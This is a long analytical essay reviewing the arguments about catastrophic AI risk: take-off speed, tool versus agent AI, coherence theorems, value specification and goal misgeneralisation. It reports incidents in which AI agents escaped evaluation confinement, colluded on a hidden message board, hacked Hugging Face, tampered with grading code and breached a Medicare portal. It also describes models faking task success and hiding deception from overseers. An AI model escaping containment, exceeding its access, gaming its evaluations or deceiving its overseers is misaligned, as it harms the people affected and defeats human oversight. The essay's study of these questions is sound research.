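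Garfinkel first made this argument to a wide audience in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He said that the written case for catastrophic accidents consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and that hardly any skeptical expert had gone through it point by point. In the standard story, a single system makes a massive leap in ability, and researchers then give it a simple goal. Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect such leaps, and he doubted that human preferences would be especially hard for a machine to learn. He also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons keep changing. He said such a community should suspect itself of motivated reasoning.

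Garfinkel developed the objection in a long interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He separated two jumps that people tend to conflate. Bostrom and others had discussed at length whether a human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent, but had said much less about how the human-level AI would arrive. Garfinkel thought that many of their arguments relied on an unstated "brain in a box" assumption, in which AI does little of importance for years and then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a machine with roughly the abilities of a person.

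He found a gradual path more natural, in which AI systems can do some new tasks each year and individual systems slowly become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it is far better than people at most things, and many other very capable systems already exist.

If AI capability grows gradually, people can extrapolate from trends to see trouble coming, and they can use AI tools to monitor other AI systems. Flaws in a method of building AI should also cause minor failures before anyone relies on the method where failure would be catastrophic, so developers can learn what works and adjust. Garfinkel did not claim that gradual growth solves the problem. Governments have handled climate change badly even though it has been gradual and visible, but he thought they would have done worse if the climate had changed overnight.

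Howie Lempel, the interviewer, raised Bostrom's reply that a clever enough AI will give no warning. Garfinkel answered that if training encourages deception, people should see clumsy deception first. He mentioned a simulated robot gripper that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be touching the object. This is a good answer if an AI's skill at deceiving grows gradually along with its other abilities. It is less effective against the worry that a system will behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave, because the lack of earlier failures would look just like safety.

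Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10 per cent, a figure he called somewhat made up. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster. If it did, he put the chance of the shift happening within about two years below 5 per cent. He knew the opposing arguments, including the chimpanzee comparison and the idea that one crucial insight might unlock general intelligence, but he had found no version of the chimpanzee argument longer than a page. Some people had told him that this criticism was unfair, because an argument can be good even if nobody has written it up. He also conceded that anyone who expected machines to make human labour irrelevant within ten years must also expect something "pretty jumpy".

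### The case without a jump

By 2019 some proponents had stopped relying on a sudden jump in capability. Adamczewski described how Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace kept Bostrom's concern about AI systems with the wrong goals but allowed for gradual progress. In their version, companies deploy such systems throughout the economy, and human values slowly lose influence over what happens. The danger depends on whether AI systems together are far ahead of people, not on whether one AI is far ahead of the rest. Other writers turned to different dangers, such as misuse, war between great powers, and competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated the people working on AI.

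The obvious objection to the gradual version is that people would correct the systems early, while they are still weak. Readers of the essay suggested reasons people might not. One thought that an early system with visibly bad goals might be hard to fix and still useful enough to keep. Another was confident that a take-off lasting 200 years would be slow enough, and less confident the faster the take-off. This reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, each setting off a political quarrel, with some countries banning research while others sped it up.

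Carlsmith wrote the most complete version without a jump. He noticed that people used the word "take-off" for at least five different things:

- a fast take-off, which simply takes little time;
- a discontinuous take-off, which is much faster than past trends would have predicted;
- a concentrated take-off, which leaves one group or system with far more powerful AI than anyone else;
- an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that growth becomes explosive for a time;
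- recursive self-improvement, in which one particular system repeatedly improves itself.

Fast progress, self-improving AI and a break from past trends don't have to occur together. Progress could be fast because developers suddenly have a lot of spare computing power, even if no AI improves itself. It could also be fast while following past trends, with many developers at about the same level. And if AI does improve itself, the gains could shrink with each round instead of growing.

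Carlsmith assumed none of the five. He observed that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or institution rules it. He argued that people could end up in the same position if the strongest AI systems sought power and drove most scientific and economic growth. His argument therefore doesn't need a decisive strategic advantage, the first of three things that the sudden jump provides in Bostrom's argument. To replace the other two, Carlsmith has to explain why people would fail to learn from the smaller failures that Garfinkel predicted.

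### Did the case really change?

Critics' objections to the premise of a sudden jump in AI capability were productive if they undermined it and led proponents to drop it. Carlsmith leans towards the view that the premise was never essential, which would mean the critics had attacked an illustration. He thought the basic idea had stayed fairly constant, and he did not consider a sudden or concentrated take-off essential to the case, though people sometimes treated it that way.

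Søren Elverlin answered Garfinkel's interview in two video presentations for the AISafety.com reading group. He said that a number of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. Lempel replied that Garfinkel had explained several of his points more fully in writing, and Elverlin agreed that he might have been wrong to pass over those documents.

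The old texts give Elverlin some support. Yudkowsky said that his argument could survive a two-year foom, and Bostrom did not rule out a slow take-off. But showing that *Superintelligence* does not state the brain-in-a-box assumption is no defence if its conclusion depends on it. Garfinkel's complaint was that, as far as he could remember, the book never argues for that assumption directly. He later clarified that he did not think the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence was false, only that they were far from enough to establish a high risk. The assumption of a sudden jump, by contrast, might be false.

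Both sides can be right. The worry that powerful agents with bad goals might take control survived without the jump, but Bostrom's case that they probably would was weakened, because three of his reasons depended on it. Judged by what happened to the published argument, the objection succeeded, because a premise that mattered in 2014 is missing from the 2021 version. Hanson, Christiano and Garfinkel had all argued against that premise by then, so it is hard to say which of them deserves the credit.

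### Warning shots, predicted and real

People can check Garfinkel's prediction of small failures. Carlsmith agreed with much of it. His examples of warning shots were systems that lie to people, break out of contained environments, gain unauthorised access to resources or tamper with the channels that deliver their rewards. He thought it better for these to come early, when there is more time to learn from them.

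But Carlsmith thought it too optimistic to rely on warning shots. People may notice a problem without solving it, and a quick fix can hide the cause. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may only teach it to avoid lies that people detect. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems grow more capable, even if they are no safer, because a more capable system is better at predicting what it will be caught doing. And some developers may continue despite the warnings, for profit or because they think the risk is small. Carlsmith again compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, and the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

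In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. In the same month, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

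In these events, the agents escaped their confinement, gained unauthorized access and interfered with how they were graded, matching three of the four examples Carlsmith had given five years earlier. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". The break-in is weaker evidence about power-seeking, because the agents broke in apparently to get information about a test, and hacking is more likely than usual in an evaluation of hacking skills. Still, Garfinkel and Carlsmith were right that serious but survivable failures would come before any catastrophe.

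Garfinkel also expected people to notice such failures and respond, but the record on this is mixed. Smaller incidents had come first. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune (October 2026) counted 19 published cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, most of them from May or June. But in June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government could not respond until September, when it first heard of the breach, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

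The break-in led to an outside investigation by METR within weeks and a lawsuit by California on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Investigation, disclosure and legal pressure are the kind of correction that Garfinkel had in mind. But none of them establishes that developers have fixed whatever made the agents behave as they did, and it is too early to know whether the lawsuit will change how companies build AI.

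### Is the jump coming back?

A warning shot helps less if people have little time before much stronger systems arrive, and by late 2026 that time looked short. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

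A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase every year. If that continued, a 27-hour horizon would become about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. This is a fast take-off in Carlsmith's sense, but not a discontinuity as long as it stays on trend. Steady doubling is ordinary exponential growth and not yet an intelligence explosion, which would require doubling times to keep getting shorter. The horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months, doubling about every 4.2 months. That is only a little slower than every 3.6 months, and the difference means little because the tasks changed in between.

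The more direct reason to expect an explosion is what the models can now do. In the 2020 interview, Lempel asked whether AI that was good at programming AI might quickly lead to something much stronger. Garfinkel replied that applied science consists of many different tasks, which machines would take over gradually. Elverlin complained that the question was about programming AI and the answer was about science in general. That complaint looks stronger now, because METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Garfinkel's point still has some force, since AI research also depends on chips, factories and experiments that take time, and faster programming doesn't speed those up by the same amount.

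In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind on the question. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Because 2030 is within ten years of Garfinkel's interview, this would imply something close to a jump by Garfinkel's own reckoning. Others remain doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel hosted later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

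Unlike the brain in a box, the explosion now under discussion would start from systems that millions of people already use and evaluators already measure. Several companies might also go through it at about the same time, so it would not automatically lead to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. It would affect Carlsmith's argument mainly by changing the credence for Power-Seeking, which depends partly on how well people respond to warning shots. If Patel is right, people may have only a year or two to learn from incidents like the one at Hugging Face, so that credence should go up. On Erdil's median forecast, they would have more than a decade.

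## Does the case need AI systems that pursue goals?

The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom apply only to systems that pursue goals. A program that answers a question and then stops has no further goal that a shutdown would keep it from reaching. Some critics have argued that engineers can build very capable AI of this kind. Others have disputed the theory that proponents used to argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will act as if it had a goal.

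### Tools that only advise

The best-known early objection came from Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors. One of his main reasons was that the institute seemed to assume, without argument, that advanced AI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a safer system was Google Maps. It compares routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can change the settings and ask again, and nothing would lead the program to trick them into taking it. He called this kind of system a tool. In his description, tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it along with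 its likely effects and some alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, so Karnofsky thought they could build even a superhuman AI as a tool. He noted that practically all existing software could run this way. IBM's Watson, which had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead list its candidate answers with a score for each.

He also complained that Omohundro took the disputed premise for granted by defining AI as a system that pursues goals in the world. He thought the question mattered a great deal in practice, because a tool would let people test complex plans before carrying them out. Such plans usually fail without testing, so he put the chance of a disastrous outcome from an all-powerful agent above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its goals.

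Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and thought the point about tools was mistaken, but he conceded that the institute had never clearly answered it in writing. Yudkowsky then wrote a long answer. He argued that showing someone a plan sounds simple only in English. A program has to pick one explanation out of all the possible ones, so it needs a model of the user and a way to measure how good an explanation is, and the obvious measures can go wrong. For a program that judges explanations by how accurate the user's beliefs end up, one reader imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient takes their own life in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the measure is instead how well things turn out, the program might score best by telling the user a useful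 lie.

Human approval may not help much either. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval, since cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds. His examples show that a tool can be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. He left open whether a tool might be the best design. His main claim was that building a safe tool would take the same expertise as building a safe agent.

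Muehlhauser replied that teams have an incentive to build agents because agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams carefully build only tools, the seventh may build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument and answered that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would also ignore any theory of safe goals, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such people. His answer is a reasonable criticism of the institute's research plan, but it is a much weaker objection to the case for AI risk, because he accepts that someone might build the dangerous kind of system.

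### Why people might prefer agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen developed the point about incentives in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay with later revisions. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the time, the largest possible speed-up is 1/*h*, a limit that a competitor can avoid by removing the person.

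People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", humans and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. Gwern writes that by around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern argued that agents would be more intelligent too, because a system learns faster if it can choose which data to collect and how long to think. For instance, researchers who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the observations a fixed-size trial would need. The best agent also can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent that only communicates is a tool. This proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how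 much better an agent would be.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that if an owner asks a tool for the best plan that uses all the owner's resources, that plan may be to put the tool in charge, because the tool is one of those resources. The owner would still have to agree, but Gwern's argument is a reason to think many owners would.

Language models were an early test of these claims. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gained a wide range of abilities by predicting text from a fixed collection, without acting on anything. This is evidence that a system can become highly capable with less agency than Gwern's argument about intelligence would suggest. One critic of Gwern's essay argued that static models like this would continue to do most of the intellectual work. But GPT-3 could also imitate agents well, and demand for agents appeared almost immediately. Within a few weeks, someone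 had reportedly connected it to a command line to see whether it could act by itself.

### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Drexler (2019) developed the alternative to agents in the most detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the institute that Bostrom directed. He proposed that superintelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. His standard example was a translation system, which takes in one text, produces another, and is then finished. It could draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering without planning anything beyond the translation. Drexler expected developers who improved the system for quality and efficiency to remove any computation that did not make the translation better.

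Developing new AI services would itself be a service. AI could therefore speed up AI research without obvious limit, even if no single system rewrote itself. Drexler accepted that something like an intelligence explosion could happen but denied that it required a self-improving agent.

Drexler also used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence applies less widely than people had supposed. If the orthogonality thesis is true, even a superintelligent system could have the goal of finishing one small task and stopping, and a system with that goal may have no use for survival or extra resources. Bostrom had claimed only that *many* intelligent agents would seek such things, so the two theses don't contradict each other. But it follows that someone has to explain why people would build systems with the more dangerous kind of goal.

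Drexler's answer to part of Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice was to score a system on how good the result would be *if* the client followed its plan. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 units if followed, and an honest description gives a 50 per cent chance that the client will follow it. A system that maximises the expected result scores 5 with the honest description, but would score 9 if it used flattery to raise the chance to 90 per cent, so it has a reason to manipulate. Under Drexler's scoring, both descriptions score 10 and flattery gains nothing. Drexler acknowledged that the plan itself could still be bad. He also expected competition for customers to favour advice that people find appealing over advice that is good for them.

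He disagreed with Gwern about incentives. He granted that the need for speed would push people to let AI make tactical decisions, such as how to guide missiles or trade shares. But he argued that strategic decisions leave time to think, and that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders could keep their authority without losing much. He considered the practical incentives to build self-modifying agents with open-ended goals "surprisingly weak".

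Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he found the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. A later reader pointed out an obvious gap in the argument about incentives: a person who wants more money would value an agent that earns it by any available means with almost no supervision, which a collection of limited services does not offer. Drexler himself conceded that there was no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thought that good services would make such agents easier to build, and he expected people to build them unless someone actively prevented it.

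### Must a rational system have a goal?

If rationality itself pushes every advanced system towards a goal, what engineers intend to build matters less. Omohundro's argument had this form, and Yudkowsky defended the underlying idea, usually called the coherence argument, at greater length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

If an action leads to outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its expected utility is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …, where *u* assigns a number to each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good. Transitivity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The other two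 conditions concern gambles.

The coherence argument adds that an agent who breaks these conditions can lose something for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates this with a professor choosing between job contracts. The professor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by enough to pay $20 for the swap. A corrupt dean exploits this:

1. The professor holds A and pays $20 to exchange it for C.
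2. The professor pays another $20 to exchange C for B.
3. The professor pays a third $20 to exchange B for A.

The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. No utility function fits these preferences, because *u*(A) would have to be higher than *u*(B), *u*(B) higher than *u*(C), and *u*(C) higher than *u*(A). Proponents inferred that a superintelligent system would not let anyone exploit it this way, and so would act as if it were maximising expected utility.

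In a 2018 essay, Rohin Shah accepted the mathematics but denied that it implies anything about goals. A robot might only lie on the floor and twitch. If a utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history, the robot perfectly maximises expected utility, though nobody would say it was pursuing a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses Shah's reasoning into two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function does not show that a system has goals. Drexler similarly observed that a system that never acts, or acts only once, can't reveal inconsistent preferences.

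Shah's trick also lets us count the professor as rational, because the professor might enjoy exchanging contracts and paying the dean. To call the professor irrational, we have to assume that they care about the contracts and the money and not about the exchanges themselves. In a later discussion, Shah agreed that the argument works for a system that already cares about fairly simple things, but said that this assumes the goals from the start.

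In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) defended the weaker claim that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards goals rather than a logical necessity. This is plausible for systems that already have something like goals, since they do worse by their own standards when those goals conflict. The argument gives much less reason to expect goals in a translation system.

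The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further than Shah in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that no theorem proves that an agent must either act as an expected utility maximiser or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available to it. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume the four conditions and don't prove that an agent that breaks them runs this risk. The support for that claim comes from money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions.

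One such assumption is that the professor doesn't look ahead. Suppose the professor knows that the dean will make these three offers and will stop at the first refusal. Accepting B would lead to accepting A as well, which would leave the professor with A and $60 poorer. The professor would rather have C and be $20 poorer, and so pays once for C and refuses the next offer. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents who look ahead, but those also rely on assumptions.

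Completeness is even harder to defend. Suppose another professor cannot rank A against B, even when $20 is added to A. This professor might trade A plus $20 for B, and then B for plain A, losing $20. They can prevent this loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. A professor who follows this rule still cannot compare A with B, so no single utility function captures their preferences.

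Several readers objected that Thornley's title was misleading. They said that the theorems he discussed are real, and that "coherence theorem" had always been a loose name for results linking some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of inconsistency. This is partly a dispute about words, and it doesn't answer his point about the extra assumptions. Also in 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that even if advanced AI will avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will act as if it maximised expected utility. In practice a system only has to avoid the money pumps it actually meets, and it may do better to accept an occasional $20 loss than to make all its preferences consistent.

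### From a theorem to a forecast

By the time Thornley and Bales published these criticisms, Carlsmith's 2021 report had already stopped relying on the coherence argument. It needs only planners with strategic awareness, which Carlsmith expected people to build because they would be useful. This turned a claim about what rationality requires into a forecast about engineers and their customers, which evidence can support or undermine. The weaker premise no longer assumes:

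- that an AI system has consistent preferences or maximises expected utility;
- that intelligence produces goals by itself;
- that all advanced AI will consist of agents, since a minority of dangerous planners could be enough;
- that a planner is a single program, since several services can form one together;
- that a planner cares about the distant future.

Dropping the assumption about the distant future makes the case harder to make, because power takes time to acquire and a planner that will finish its work this afternoon has little use for it. Carlsmith therefore has to explain in his later premises why some planners would have objectives large or lasting enough to make power worth seeking.

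Carlsmith's Incentives premise closely resembles Muehlhauser's answer to Karnofsky about the seventh team. To answer the tool objection, proponents had to explain why anyone would build agents, and their explanation eventually became a numbered premise. However, Karnofsky is not among the six critics Carlsmith gave as examples, although he helped run Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked.

### What the AI agents of 2026 settle

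The forecast about demand has proved right. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. By late 2026, people were using AI agents widely, and METR's time horizons had reached 27 hours.

Karnofsky was right that very capable AI can work as a tool, since anyone can still ask a model for advice and ignore the answer. But the same model becomes an agent when someone gives it a command line and a task, so a tool is a poor default picture of advanced AI. This easy change also supports Drexler's remark about the lack of a bright line. The success of agents doesn't refute his main proposal, because he expected some services to be agents with limited tasks, and most of today's agents fit that description.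 In 2023 he judged that his general model still fit, although language models had developed very differently from what he had anticipated.

This evidence makes Carlsmith's main doubt about Incentives, that specialised systems might do the work instead, look weaker. But even raising his credence in that premise to 100 per cent would only increase his original overall estimate from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent if the other figures stayed the same.

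An agent that completes a 27-hour task has kept to an objective for that long, but this does not show that it has stable, long-term goals. It might not bring the same objective to its next assignment or resist attempts to change it. The online supplement cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests, as a sign that models take initiative. Models do take initiative, but o1 was still working on its assigned problem.

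The Hugging Face break-in is more troubling for Drexler. He expected optimisation to remove activity that did not serve the task, but the agents were scored, and learning how the scoring worked could help them score higher. A limited objective was therefore enough to produce a serious attack. But METR's explanation of the motive does not require an aim that outlasted the evaluation. Stronger evidence of a lasting goal would be a system that pursued the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks and tried to protect it from retraining.

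People could also give AI systems long-term goals on purpose, rather than by accident in training. Someone who tells an agent simply to earn money gives it an open-ended objective, and that instruction will become more attractive as agents become more reliable over long tasks.

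## Why would the goals be bad if AI understands what people want?

An agent that pursues an objective for years is dangerous only if the objective, or the way the agent pursues it, conflicts with what people want. Early writers expected such conflicts because they pictured programmers writing down a machine's goal, and they thought any goal short enough to write down would omit something important. This picture looks dated now that AI systems learn from human text. Proponents now argue mainly that training may fail to produce the intended goal, even in a system that understands what its developers intended.

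### Wishes that leave something out

Yudkowsky illustrated the early worry in a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In its example, your mother is inside a burning building, and you have a device that grants wishes exactly as you word them. You wish for her to be further from the centre of the building, and the device throws her out of it. If you add that she must survive, she might still have terrible burns. Yudkowsky thought a full description of your values would be very long, though finite because your brain is finite.

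In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute (MIRI) used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. If the broom is 99 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, and one more bucket would make it 99.5 per cent sure, the bucket adds 0.005 to its expected utility. The flood subtracts nothing, because Mickey's instructions didn't include keeping the room dry.

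Critics found it implausible that the AI in these stories could be so powerful and yet so stupid. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that a system brilliant enough to take over the world would not wreck it by misreading a simple request, because interpreting what people mean is part of intelligence. Garfinkel's objection was more about engineering. Machines learn to recognise faces from examples, even though nobody can write down the rule for doing it. In their introduction to his interview, Lempel and colleagues ask why human preferences should be any different.

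MIRI had already made nearly the same comparison. In its technical agenda, it observed that nobody could program a rule for spotting cats in pictures but a system can learn to spot them, and it proposed that machines learn human values in a similar way. So even MIRI treated the complexity of human values as a reason to have machines learn them, and that complexity does not show that the learning would fail.

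### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The same agenda gives the standard reply to Pinker, which is that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and have no inclination to carry them out. People have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, for example, and they use contraceptives anyway. Garfinkel accepts this reply. He told Lempel he disagreed with people who say a clever enough system should know not to make paperclips out of everyone.

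OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what its users meant. This started a dispute about what MIRI had been claiming all along. The researcher Matthew Barnett made the fullest case against MIRI in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that MIRI's writers had expected two separate difficulties. One was getting an AI to care about human values. The other was "value identification", which means producing a function that rates how good any described outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would.

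A value function must report human values as well as understand them, because a system that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its judgement when asked. Barnett thought its successors could soon serve as an adequate value function, which would leave the problem of getting an AI to care about the function's output. He concluded that MIRI should consider alignment easier than it once did.

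Much of Barnett's evidence came from earlier talks and writings. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a fable about programmers who misspecify a utility function. Soares wrote in the same year that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". MIRI's defenders often cited an essay by their colleague Rob Bensinger, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Barnett pointed out that Bensinger's genie follows the objective its programmers gave it too faithfully, ignoring what they meant.

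Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people, but Barnett had not accused him of that. Soares had a more relevant answer. He had long held that most of the problem lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, and much less of it in choosing the goal. On that view, an excellent account of what is valuable helps little if nobody knows how to make a system pursue it. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language before it could match humans at science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

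Others doubted that GPT-4's judgements would be good enough for the purpose. Suppose a model misjudges one outcome in a million. Someone who asks it about ten outcomes will almost certainly see no mistake. But a powerful system that searches a billion outcomes for the one with the highest score will encounter about a thousand mistakes, and may well select an outcome that the model badly overrates. Barnett's proposal is therefore safer for checking plans that people might have thought of themselves than for directing an unlimited search.

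MIRI's old agenda says that writing out people's intentions in full is implausible, if not impossible, and that understanding those intentions is not enough. This supports both Barnett's claim that MIRI had treated specification as a serious problem and MIRI's reply that it had never been the whole problem. In Carlsmith's terms, the Alignment Difficulty premise lost one of the arguments for it. How far its credence should fall depends on how much of the difficulty came from specification. In Barnett's admittedly rough summary of MIRI's position, choosing the right values is only about 1 per cent of the problem.

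A year later, Barnett regretted his wording and restated the point more simply. He wrote that around 2015 many people in AI safety expected a general AI to follow its assigned goal rigidly to some disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users intend. This objection is stronger because it concerns what the models do, not only what they can say. It does not settle whether they will behave the same way in situations unlike their training.

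### Goals that training fails to instil

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had given that doubt a precise form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Developers choose a way to score a neural network's behaviour, and an automatic process adjusts the network until it scores well, without anyone writing a goal into it. The finished network may itself search for plans that achieve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, and its objective need not match the one behind the scores. They distinguish outer alignment, which means scoring the right thing, from inner alignment, which means that the learned optimiser adopts the objective behind the scores.

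A simple game shows how inner alignment can fail. Barnett himself suggested it in 2019, and Lauro Langosco and colleagues later built it. An agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, so every key can be used to open a chest. An agent whose main goal is collecting keys therefore scores about as well as one whose goal is opening chests.

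The researchers then reversed the proportions, with ten keys and five chests. Five of the keys were now useless, but the agent tended to keep collecting them. It still navigated the maze well but had learned the wrong priority. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its developers did not intend. The reward was not misspecified, since it was for opening chests throughout.

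The agent in the maze doesn't know what its designers want. A more capable system might know that they care about chests and still go after keys, which explains how the comparison with contraceptives could apply to AI. The designers could remove the ambiguity by including mazes with spare keys in training. But this only works if they can foresee which differences will matter and reproduce them in training, which is much harder when the difference is that the system has real power.

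Carlsmith's 2021 report includes both kinds of failure, under the headings "problems with proxies" and "problems with search". Showing that AI can learn human preferences the way it learns to recognize faces therefore answers only part of his case. A recent essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, describes the current form of the worry, which is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Training might leave a system with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores, and these could lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar inputs. The essay treats this concern as serious, but less worrying than Yudkowsky thinks it is.

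Garfinkel had a different reason to expect fewer bad goals. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he argued that developers usually create a system's abilities and its goals in the same process. Classic accounts instead describe a race in which AI grows more intelligent while researchers hurry to work out what goal to give it. Garfinkel imagined training a house-cleaning robot with a reward for removing dust. It would rip open cushions to get at the dust inside and throw out dusty valuables, so nobody would want to use it. Developers won't have a useful cleaning robot until they find better ways to convey what they want. On this view, capable products have to wait for alignment research, which makes the deadline less urgent.

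Garfinkel admitted that there might be an "unhappy valley", where alignment methods are good enough to make a system seem right but don't actually make it right. An AI that plans cities might be one example, because the harm from a bad plan is much harder to see than a torn cushion. The agent in the maze is another, because during training it looks as if it wants to open chests. Garfinkel's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt stories about brooms and paperclips, but a weaker reason to doubt that training could leave less visible faults.

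### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

The claim that a system can know what people want without wanting it relies on something like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Two philosophers have argued that this thesis cannot do the job that proponents give it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
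2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They accept both premises but think that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If so, the argument is invalid because the word changes meaning between premises.

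Müller and Cannon then try using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, they think the second is probably false. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for moral reasons. For example, a person brought up to count grains of sand might decide to stop. A system that greatly surpasses people in every intellectual activity should also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them.

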